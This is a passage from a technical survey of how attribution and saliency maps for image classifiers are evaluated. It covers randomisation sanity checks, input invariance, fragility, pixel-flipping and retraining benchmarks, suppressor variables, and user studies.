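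For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has the values (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with a signal of +1 from above and once with −1.

| Method | Filters in the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Active ones, with either signal | (0, 0) |
| Deconvnet without pooling | Those with a signal of +1, active or not | (0, 0) |
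| Guided backpropagation | Active ones with a signal of +1 | (2, 0) |

Guided backpropagation returns the patch at twice its strength, (2, 0). It returns the same values for another class, with every signal reversed. In a real random network, the first two results would be noise around zero.

The recovery works because convolutional filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels are enough to recover a colour image closely. A fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units did worse than a convolutional one with 64 filters. Max pooling makes the deconvnet behave the same way, because the switches mostly point to active units and so replace the missing ReLU records. This explains why Springenberg and colleagues got no recognisable pictures from a deconvnet without switches.

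In a trained network the recovery is only partial. The convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and these disappear from the map. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained convolutional layers of VGG-16 but randomised its fully connected layers, the guided map hardly changed. What the map leaves out therefore depends on the training of the convolutional layers, and hardly at all on the fully connected layers, which choose between the classes.

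They also made maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 photographs. The distance between the two maps was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet. In another test, a tiny alteration to an image of a panda made VGG-16 label it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the other two stayed almost the same.

The two papers differ on plain gradients. Mahendran and Vedaldi thought that these maps, too, hardly depended on the chosen unit. Both observations may be correct, because two speckled maps can cover the same object and look alike to a person, yet differ at nearly every pixel and so be a large distance apart.

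The problem extends beyond these two methods. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) studied eight methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition. They found that, for every method except DeepLIFT, the maps did not depend on the weights in later layers.

### Randomising the weights and the labels

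In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) presented a repeatable test of whether a map depends on the network. They made a map from a trained network, replaced some or all of its weights with random numbers, made the map again and compared the two. In the cascading version, they randomised the layers one after another, from the output back towards the input, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers and left the rest intact.

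They used Inception v3, an ImageNet network that they randomised in 17 steps, and two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected. They trained each of the smaller ones on handwritten digits and on small pictures of clothes. Four measures compared the maps:

- the rank correlation of the pixels' relevances, with their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches
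- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

As a check on the measures, they compared maps of 50 photographs with random noise. All four scores were close to zero.

In their other test, they shuffled the training labels and trained the smaller networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps look like those of a properly trained network, the maps cannot show how the properly trained network tells a 3 from an 8.

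| Method | Random weights | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | Signs change, shape of the object remains | Signs change, shape of the object remains |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Most of the digit still has positive relevance |

Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, also failed the test with random weights. Its maps had led online workers to rate VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet. Adebayo and colleagues also applied guided backpropagation to a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. The maps from the trained network were virtually indistinguishable from those of a network with completely random weights.

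They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a network. Its output looks much like a guided backpropagation map, and it often coincides with the parts of the object a person would expect to matter. Even a single random convolutional filter can produce this effect. In a network that sums the outputs of one 3 by 3 filter after a ReLU, a pixel's derivative depends only on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area and changes at an edge.

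Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the table suggests. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores were close to those of guided backpropagation, which were the highest, so its pass is based on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

Prediction difference analysis would probably give a mixed result if the network were randomised. It uses only the network's outputs, so its numbers must change when the outputs do, but pixels that can be predicted from their surroundings get a relevance near zero in any network. Randomisation should therefore change the signs of the relevance values but might well leave the outlines in the map intact.

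### What the comparison itself contributes

The mixed result for integrated gradients came out of a dispute over how the maps were compared. A workshop paper by four of the same researchers, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), had reported that random and trained networks give similar maps. In a note on that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that for integrated gradients the similarity was an artefact of using absolute values and including the black background of the digits.

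With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a relevance of zero whatever the network does, and nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit are black. These shared zeros inflate the rank correlation between two maps. If eight of ten pixels are black and the maps rank the other two in opposite order, the correlation is still 0.98. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4 as soon as they randomised the output layer. It fell no further because integrated gradients multiplies by the input, which both maps share. Two maps made by multiplying a digit by random numbers correlate at 0.42. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero.

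Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the drop in the full paper, where they reported signed correlations. They still warned that a viewer who sees the outline of a bird after most of the network has become random may mistake the map for a real explanation. Sundararajan and Taly agreed that displays need more work. Software usually stretches each map to the full range of brightness, which hides that the total relevance has shrunk almost to nothing.

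### What the task contributes

Yona and Greenfeld raised a different objection in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021). A correct map of a network trained on handwritten digits highlights the digit, and a map of a random network may do the same because the picture contains nothing else to respond to. In that case, the similarity between the two maps is not evidence for or against the method.

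They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from what a random network produces:

- Half of the digits lack their bottom half, and the network must say which ones.
- A digit may have a rectangle or a circle beside it. One network identifies the digit and another the added shape.
- Two photographs appear side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determines the label.

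On all three, the trained network's maps differed visibly from the random network's, and on the last two they also highlighted the right object. This was true of both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer either on the basis of these checks.

The evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, but the point about digits is sound, and it is also compatible with partial recovery. Training a network to ignore the baboon would teach its convolutional layers to filter the baboon out, and guided backpropagation shows what those layers let through. None of the three tasks checks whether the map changes with the class the user asks about, the test on which guided backpropagation does worst.

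### Noise passes, and some maps should survive

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with two tests that gave conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP scored badly when the researchers randomised the network's weights. But when they blurred the regions that each map ranked highest in 1,000 photographs, the same methods predicted the fall in the network's output better than the gradient or integrated gradients did.

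Part of the explanation is in how SSIM works. For two patches $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a term for their average brightness by a term for their contrast and pattern. The second term is

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(A, B) + c}{\mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B) + c}$$

where $c$ is a small constant. Suppose both variances are 0.01 and $c$ is 0.001. If the maps share half of their pattern, with a covariance of 0.005, this term is 0.52. If they are unrelated noise, it is 0.05. A method that drew random numbers and never looked at the network would therefore get one of the best possible scores. Real gradients are not random, but they are noisy, and the score cannot separate the effect of the new weights from the noise in the method.

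Randomising a network from the top down leaves its lower layers unchanged until the last steps. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot respond to it either. Binder and colleagues kept the lower layers of VGG-16 and randomised the rest five times. The lake, grass and skin in the photographs stayed irrelevant in the LRP maps each time, as they should have.

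Strong activations also tend to remain influential after weights are randomised. Suppose two groups have the same number of activations, but those in one group are ten times as large, and each group is summed with random weights. If the strong group's total is positive, the weak group's total exceeds it only about 3% of the time. Residual networks preserve even more of the original signal because their skip connections carry values past the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of a ResNet-34, its class scores still correlated with the old ones, so a faithful map should have changed little.

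This is a convincing case against ranking methods by how much their maps change. The objection to guided backpropagation still stands, because its maps stayed the same even when no trained weights were left, and they barely depend on the choice of class. The better result with blurring may be partly due to the test, since guided maps highlight edges and fine texture, which a blur removes.

Binder and colleagues accept the basic idea of the check but recommend it only as a yes-or-no test of whether randomisation affects the map at all. Most recent work now takes roughly that position. Sarpong and Commey call the checks necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses one as a "complementary diagnostic tool", and *Playing the network backward* (2026) runs the cascading test but omits SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation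 measures, describes a 2024 version that averages over noisy copies of the input to make the result more stable.

The choice of similarity measure can still reverse the result of a randomisation test. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer that produces a map as part of its own computation. After full randomisation, the rank correlation between the patches in the old and new maps was negative, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Yet the maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which would by itself suggest a clear failure. The cosine similarity was high because both maps were smooth and had no negative values.

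A useful control is to compare the map with the input as well. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a weather model, using five sets of random weights and 100 predictions, half of which were the model's worst. Integrated gradients gave stable results across predictions, and gradient times input also did well.

There is less agreement about what the failing methods are good for. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) notes that people have used them successfully to detect spurious cues, and argues that their maps represent the input information that went into a decision, not how much each pixel mattered. That fits the tests with two objects in one image. Such a map would then show what information got through the lower layers, which is useful to know but is not what most users think it shows.

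### Adding a constant to every pixel

The randomisation tests look for maps that fail to change when they should. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, looked for maps that change when they should not. They added a constant to every pixel and adjusted the network's biases to cancel it out. If the first layer computes $w^{\top}x + b$ and the shift is $m$, the new bias is $b - w^{\top}m$, and

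$$w^{\top}(x + m) + (b - w^{\top}m) = w^{\top}x + b$$

Everything after this step is identical, so the two networks give the same output for every image. Kindermans and colleagues argued that the maps should be identical too, a requirement they call input invariance.

A linear model with weights (2, −1) and a bias of 0 maps the input (1, 1) to 2 − 1 = 1. Adding 1 to both pixels changes the input to (2, 2), and changing the bias to −1 keeps the output at 4 − 2 − 1 = 1. The table also includes a prediction difference, assuming that each original pixel averages 0.5.

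| | Input (1, 1), bias 0 | Input (2, 2), bias −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (2, −1) | (4, −2) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline shifted with the input | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Prediction difference | (1, −0.5) | (1, −0.5) |

Gradient times input doubles although nothing about the decision has changed. The integrated gradients map stays the same if the baseline is shifted as well. Black, for example, moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the input's distance from the baseline does not change. Occlusion needs a similar correction, because the old grey value represents a different shade after the shift. A prediction difference needs no correction, provided that the samples come from the shifted data.

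Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1 in one network and from −1 to 0 in the other. The gradient and guided backpropagation passed. Gradient times input, LRP, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline failed, but integrated gradients with a black baseline passed. SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. Guided backpropagation's success shows that this test has little to do with the previous one. The map from guided backpropagation depends only on the weights and on which units are active, and the shift changes neither.

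They then made the black baseline fail too, by adding a chequered pattern instead of a constant. They had defined black as an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data, which has no chequers. The difference between input and baseline therefore contained the pattern, which appeared in the map. In the two-pixel example, adding 1 to only the first pixel gives the input (2, 1) and a bias of −2. A uniform baseline of (0, 0) then gives the map (4, −1), while the correctly shifted baseline of (1, 0) gives (2, −1) as before.

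So the difference always disappears if the baseline goes through the same transformation as the input. This answers the objection that the method is inconsistent, but the user has to know the transformation. A strange baseline is easy to spot in photographs, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where nobody can check a map by looking at it.

By November 2026, the shift test and the randomisation tests had become standard citations for the weaknesses of attribution. Barez, Wu and colleagues cite both in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of networks. They consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and a first audit, but not enough on its own to explain the computation inside the model.

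### Small changes that move the map

A map can also change a lot when the photograph barely changes. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for alterations too faint to see that moved the map's highlights without changing the predicted label. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) reproduces three of their examples, for the gradient, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients. In each, the highlights shift to places that a person would not consider important.

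This kind of attack moves an image along the boundary between two classes, rather than across it as an ordinary adversarial attack does. The label stays the same, but the direction of steepest change can be quite different. For example, on the curve $S(x) = x + 0.01\sin(100x)$, moving from 0 to just 0.031 changes the derivative from 2 to almost 0.

Both derivatives are correct. Ghorbani and colleagues note that the map of the altered photograph measures sensitivity at that photograph, so their attack does not show that the method is broken. It does mean that someone could tamper with an explanation without changing the prediction, and that a viewer should not conclude much from one map of one image.

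Some of the fragility comes from the network. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes training a digit classifier on images altered to distort its maps, which made its gradient maps much harder to distort and had little effect on accuracy. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that networks which resist ordinary adversarial attacks generally have gradient maps that follow the structures in the image more closely.

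Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, conclude that the usual tests count the network's faults as faults of the attribution method. Those tests treat two images as similar if their pixels are close, even though the network may respond to them differently. In one of their examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel made the network misclassify about half of the noisy copies, and noise of up to 0.06 raised this to 85%. If the network responds so differently to the copies, a good map of its decisions should differ too.

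They therefore count an image $\tilde{x}$ as similar to $x$ only if the network's score for the predicted class is also close:

$$|S_c(x) - S_c(\tilde{x})| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2 \le \rho$$

Finding such images requires training a small generative network for each photograph, which takes 46 seconds to three minutes. A method's score is the average distance between the map of the original photograph and the maps of the generated images. A low score means the method is robust.

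For digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays, they trained one network well and stopped training another after one or two passes through the data. They reasoned that a good measure of attribution methods should rank the methods in the same order for both networks. An older measure based on nearby training images failed this test. On the colour photographs, it ranked integrated gradients last for the good network and fourth for the bad one. The new measure gave the same order each time.

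The criticism of the older tests is persuasive, but the replacement also has problems. A method whose relevances are small numbers will show small distances on any network unless the maps are rescaled first, and this alone could produce a consistent ranking. The test also allows a large difference in the score. Kiourti and colleagues show images with $\delta = 5$, and with two classes, a drop of 5 in one score can take a probability from 0.99 to 0.40. More fundamentally, a robust map need not depend on the network. An edge detector would score well on either measure, and guided backpropagation's map of the panda barely changed even when VGG-16 had started to predict a hat.

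## 2015 to 2026: measuring whether a map is right

A map can pass the randomisation tests and still rank the wrong pixels highest. Researchers have no correct map to compare it with, so they have relied on indirect tests. They delete the pixels that a map marks and see whether the network's output falls, build tasks whose answer they already know, or give people the maps and measure whether this helps them.

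### Pixel flipping

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, turned deletion into a general test for heat maps, now known as pixel flipping:

1. Divide the image into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and rank the squares by their relevance.
2. Replace the top square with random colours and record the network's score for the class.
3. Do the same with the next square, leaving the earlier ones replaced, and continue until $L$ squares are gone.

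If $\mathbf{x}^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, the result is the area over the perturbation curve:

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1} \left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} f(\mathbf{x}^{(0)}) - f(\mathbf{x}^{(k)}) \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all images. A good map ranks the important squares first, so the score falls early and the area is large.

Samek and colleagues used 5,040 images each from ImageNet and two collections of scenes, SUN397 and MIT Places. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of the image, and repeated the random filling ten times. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) had the largest area on all three collections, followed by the deconvnet and then the gradient. On SUN397, the gradient maps did worse than a random order of squares.

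All five researchers had also co-written the original LRP paper, but the comparison's treatment of signs is a more serious problem. LRP ranks evidence against the class last. The gradient maps had no signs, so they could rank such evidence near the top, where deleting it raises the score. The test therefore favours signed methods. Samek and colleagues themselves say that sensitivity analysis addresses a slightly different problem.

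They also compared the maps' file sizes, on the theory that a good map is simple and compresses well, although a blank map would compress even better. LRP's maps for ImageNet averaged 154 kilobytes and the gradient's averaged 177.

### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (2018) introduced two scores that are still in common use. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the class probability as pixels are removed in order of relevance. The insertion score is the same measure as pixels are restored in that order. A better map has a lower deletion score and a higher insertion score. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) describes the original set-up, in which deleted pixels were set to a constant value and insertion started from a blurred copy of the photograph. In one example, covering about 4% of the pixels was enough to change the label.

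Suppose a photograph has five patches, and two maps rank them differently. The table gives the class probability after each deletion.

| Patches deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

Joining the points with straight lines gives map A a deletion score of

$$\frac{0.90/2 + 0.50 + 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05/2}{5} = 0.305$$

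and map B a score of 0.485, so map A wins. By the formula of Samek and colleagues, the areas over the curves are 0.57 and 0.42, which gives the same order.

Both curves start with the whole photograph and end with none of it, so only the order of the patches affects the result. A map that assigns 90% of the relevance to the top patch gets the same result as one that assigns it 21%, if both rank the patches in the same order. These tests can't check the sizes of the relevances, which methods that divide up the network's score were designed to get right.

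The two scores also favour different kinds of map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) tested a MobileNetV2 network on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps had better deletion scores, while more spread-out maps had better insertion scores. Removing a few crucial pixels may be enough to change a classification, but restoring it takes more of the object. The paper treats deletion as the better score because its first steps stay close to the real photograph, whereas insertion in that experiment started from a black image.

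### Retraining after deletion

A photograph full of small holes resembles nothing in the training data, so the network may fail because the input is strange rather than because anything important is missing. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that both effects contribute to the fall in the network's score during pixel flipping. Filling the holes more naturally reduces the problem but may not remove it. When *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used a simple inpainting algorithm, the score at first fell by far the fastest with integrated gradients, then levelled off. The paper connects this with adversarial examples, which did not affect the results for occlusion and LRP.

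Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. When they deleted 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs with the same proportion of pixels missing reached 63.53%. Most of the information was evidently still in the photographs, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on images with missing pixels.

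Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), applies this to attribution maps. It makes a map of every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked 10% to 90% of pixels with the average colour, trains a network from scratch on the result, and measures its accuracy. If the maps are good, accuracy should fall a lot. They repeated each training run five times and included two rankings that do not depend on the network, a random order and a Sobel filter (a simple edge detector). The table shows the accuracy with 90% of the pixels replaced.

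| Ranking used for deletion | Birdsnap (bird species) | Food-101 (dishes) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random order | 38.12% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Gradient | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 59.76% | 75.69% |
| SmoothGrad | 65.02% | 83.14% |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 9.23% | 15.69% |

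The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than a random ordering of pixels, and SmoothGrad did even worse. A network given only the 10% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked lowest identified birds almost as well as one given the whole image.

Much of this apparent failure comes from the sign again. Hooker and colleagues ranked signed values, so a pixel with a large negative derivative was ranked last and kept. If four pixels have relevances of 3, 0.1, 0 and −3, deleting the top three leaves the −3, although the score is as sensitive to that pixel as to the first. When the researchers squared the values before ranking them, the three basic methods did slightly better than random, which is a fairer summary of their performance but still a poor result.

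The two clear winners both start from 15 noisy copies of the image. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the derivatives $g$, and VarGrad takes their variance. They give similar maps because

$$\mathrm{mean}(g^2) = \mathrm{mean}(g)^2 + \mathrm{variance}(g)$$

and for many images the first term on the right is small. Hooker and colleagues noticed that both methods seemed to delete whole objects, while the others deleted pixels scattered over the image. They could not say why this worked so well.

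They also acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one the maps explain, an objection researchers had raised in 2008. Redundant features are another difficulty, because accuracy does not fall until all of them are removed.

### Random rectangles and blurred maps

Maps that delete whole objects may succeed more because of the shape of the holes than because of the network. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) applied ROAR to another set of bird photographs with two rankings that ignore both the network and the picture. One deletes random pixels and the other a single random rectangle.

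| Share of the photograph deleted | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.56% | 70.99% | 61.95% |
| Random rectangle | 65.86% | 28.15% | 5.33% |

The rectangle scores very well as an explanation on this test because a network can learn to guess scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but a solid hole leaves it no neighbours to use. Hooker and colleagues included a random baseline, but it removed only scattered pixels, so it was much easier to beat than a rectangle would have been.

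Song and colleagues also blurred the maps of real attribution methods before running the test. If $A$ is the map, $k$ the blur, $X$ the image and $Z$ everything about the network and the method, the data processing inequality says that

$$I(Z;\, k(A) \mid X) \le I(Z;\, A \mid X)$$

where $I$ measures shared information. Blurring can lose information about the network but can't add any. Yet a standard blur improved the average result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It did so in 78 of 81 with ROAD, a 2022 variant of ROAR designed to reduce such confounding. Even among unblurred maps, the amount of variation between neighbouring values accounted for 82% to 95% of the differences in accuracy between methods. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had met the same effect on small photographs: smoothing its own maps brought their ROAR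 results level with those of Grad-CAM.

The inequality does not rule out that a blurred map ranks the pixels more accurately than the original. An average of several noisy thermometer readings contains no more information than the readings themselves, but it is usually closer to the true temperature. The random rectangle is stronger evidence because it has no underlying signal to recover. Song and colleagues want people to keep using ROAR, but recommend reporting how blurry the maps are alongside the scores.

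### The choice of filling

Every version of the deletion test replaces the deleted pixels with some value, and the choice of value can change which of two maps does better. For example, suppose a network takes two pixels and computes the score $(1 - x_1) + x_2$, which reaches its maximum of 2 when the first pixel is black (0) and the second is white (1). If deleted pixels in that input are replaced with black, deleting $x_1$ changes nothing and deleting $x_2$ lowers the score to 1. If they are replaced with white, the effects are swapped. A map that ranks $x_1$ first therefore does better than one that ranks $x_2$ first when the replacement is white, but worse when it is black.

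*Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of covering superpixels by measuring how much each changed the network's prediction. Filling each superpixel with its own average colour hid less from the network than filling them all with one colour, whichever colour was used. The difference grew with the number of superpixels, because small superpixels are already nearly uniform and averaging their colours barely changes them.

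In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) compared 40 ways of filling in removed pixels, from average colours to modern image generators. They found that pixel flipping gave contradictory rankings of attribution methods. The results also depended on whether the test removed the most or the least influential pixels first. They proposed running the test in both orders and subtracting one area under the curve from the other. If map A has an area of 0.31 when the most important patches go first and 0.75 when they go last, it scores 0.44. A filling that disrupts the network's predictions lowers both curves, so the subtraction cancels some of its effect. The combined score gave consistent rankings across fillings, but consistency doesn't show that the rankings are correct.

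Deletion and insertion are still in use. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues reported both in 2026, but warned that the altered images are unlike any the model was trained on. They left out two other common measures, average drop and average increase, because a 2024 paper had found a flaw in them.

### Suppressors and the meaning of a right answer

Researchers who design their own data know which features contain the answer and can check a map against them. Earlier examples include the polygons that Bach and colleagues used and the DNA patterns that Shrikumar and colleagues inserted. But it is unclear whether a correct map should mark suppressor variables, which, as described at the start, help a model even though they contain no information about the answer.

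Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) raised this problem for brain scans in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. As an example with classes, a classifier might have to tell cats from dogs using two pixels from photographs taken through haze. One pixel lies on the animal and has the value $x_1 = z + d$, where $z$ is 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat, and $d$ is the haze. The other lies on the background and shows only the haze, so $x_2 = d$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ always equals $z$, so the best classifier has weights of 1 and −1.

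Suppose the haze follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Without the background pixel, the classifier can use only $z + d$, which has the wrong sign in 31% of photographs. Deleting that pixel therefore lowers accuracy by 31 percentage points, so a map that marks it will score higher on a deletion test.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues showed how to get from the weights to the features that vary with the answer. One multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the features:

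$$\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The background pixel gets 0. They call the result a pattern. It describes the data, while the weights describe the classifier.

The same distinction affects the evidence for retraining. Hooker and colleagues supported ROAR with artificial data in which only four of 16 features contained any signal. They treated a ranking that put the other 12 first as the worst possible. When they deleted features in that order without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, and they concluded that the test had wrongly approved a useless ranking. With retraining, accuracy held until only the four informative features were left.

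But their formula adds the same source of noise to all 16 features, in different amounts. The original model could therefore use the 12 features without signal, called suppressors, to cancel the noise in the other four, so deleting them really did harm that model. Deletion without retraining measures what a particular network uses, though unfamiliar inputs distort the result. Deletion with retraining measures what the data contain. A map can therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without being wrong.

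### Watermarks on cats and dogs

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether maps can be used to tell a harmful shortcut from a harmless feature. They made three training sets from 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark in the upper part of the picture. In the balanced set, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, and the third set had no watermarks. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each set, using five divisions of the data and five random starting points.

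The table gives the networks' performance as the probability that a random photograph from one class gets a higher score for that class than a random photograph from the other.

| Training set | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The network in the first row has learned a shortcut, since its performance drops when the watermark stops predicting the class. If attribution maps reveal shortcuts, they should assign much more relevance to the watermark in this network than in the balanced one.

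Clark and colleagues divided the average relevance in the watermark's area by the average over the whole image. This ratio hardly depended on the network's training set. It was about 1 for test photographs without a watermark and about 2 for the same photographs with one. The next table shows how much of the variation in the ratio each factor explained across the confounded and balanced networks.

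| Method | Watermark present in the test image | Watermark predicted the class in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | 61% | 2% |
| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 67% | 3% |

An edge detector, which does not use the network, produced a similar pattern. The watermark's presence explained 39% of the variation in the detector's output and 51% of the variation in the brightness of the raw image.

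Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 meant black and 0 meant white. The pictures and the networks' performance stayed much the same, but a watermark now lowered the relevance of its area under Gradient SHAP and the epsilon rule. Both methods tend to favour large input values, as do others that multiply by the input or by its distance from a black baseline. The deconvnet and the alpha-beta rule still gave watermarks more relevance, perhaps because watermarks have sharp edges. In a second study, the researchers changed the lightness of 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. Four of the five methods gave lightness more relevance in brighter images, whether or not lightness had predicted the class in training.

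They conclude that maps mainly follow visually salient structure and depend only slightly on what the network learned. For these five methods, the comparison between confounded and balanced networks is strong evidence that a bright patch on the map is not enough to diagnose a shortcut. The broader conclusion needs more caution. The watermark's relevance was highest in networks trained without watermarks, but those networks had no chance to learn to ignore it and their performance fell when it appeared, so the high relevance may have been correct.

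The study also used absolute values throughout, which discards whether the watermark counted for or against "dog". It should be evidence for "dog" in nearly every photograph in a confounded network, while its sign should vary in a balanced one, so keeping the sign might have helped tell the two networks apart. The researchers used one type of network and default settings, and did not test occlusion, prediction differences, LIME or Grad-CAM.

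### Radiologists' marks

Maps can also be checked against experts' judgement of where the evidence should be. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022) compared the maps of seven methods with radiologists' outlines of the signs of disease. As a benchmark, they measured how well other radiologists could mark the same signs. Grad-CAM generally came closest to the outlines, but all seven methods did significantly worse than the benchmark radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind them on signs that were small or had complicated shapes. Its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident.

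This result is enough to advise doctors against relying on the map to locate disease. It is weaker evidence about whether the map is faithful to the network. Clark and colleagues cite classifiers that relied on chest tubes instead of the disease. A faithful map of such a classifier would mark the tube, and radiologists would count that as a miss. A map that marks the disease can also mislead, because a lesion that stands out from the surrounding tissue may attract relevance whether or not the network uses it. Grad-CAM's coarse grid probably explains part of its difficulty with small signs, as it did with pituitary tumours.

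### Do maps help people?

The early studies of LIME and Grad-CAM were encouraging. Students noticed the snow behind the wolves, and online workers preferred the better network. Later studies used harder tasks and found smaller benefits.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked people to predict a network's output for a new image after seeing its outputs for similar images. Saliency maps helped participants notice some features the network responded to, but helped them very little in predicting its output. This fits the impossibility theorem for complete and linear methods, although that theorem concerns small changes to an input, not new photographs.

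In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked people to judge whether an image classifier was good enough to recommend. Participants failed to identify defective classifiers from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were right. The researchers also found that several methods could reveal a network's reliance on the background, but none could reliably identify mislabelled training examples. People may therefore fail to draw the right conclusion from a map even when it contains the information they need.

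*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more inclined to trust a prediction even when it was wrong, and did not let them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones well enough to be useful. A map always highlights something, and a viewer who sees a plausible region has little reason to ask whether the network's label is right.

### A watermark on the horses

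Maps have nevertheless exposed real faults. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case, the watermark mentioned at the beginning. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioner's body language. An image classifier recognised horses accurately, but LRP assigned high relevance to a photographer's watermark in the corner of many of the horse pictures. When the researchers erased the watermark, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the picture "horse".

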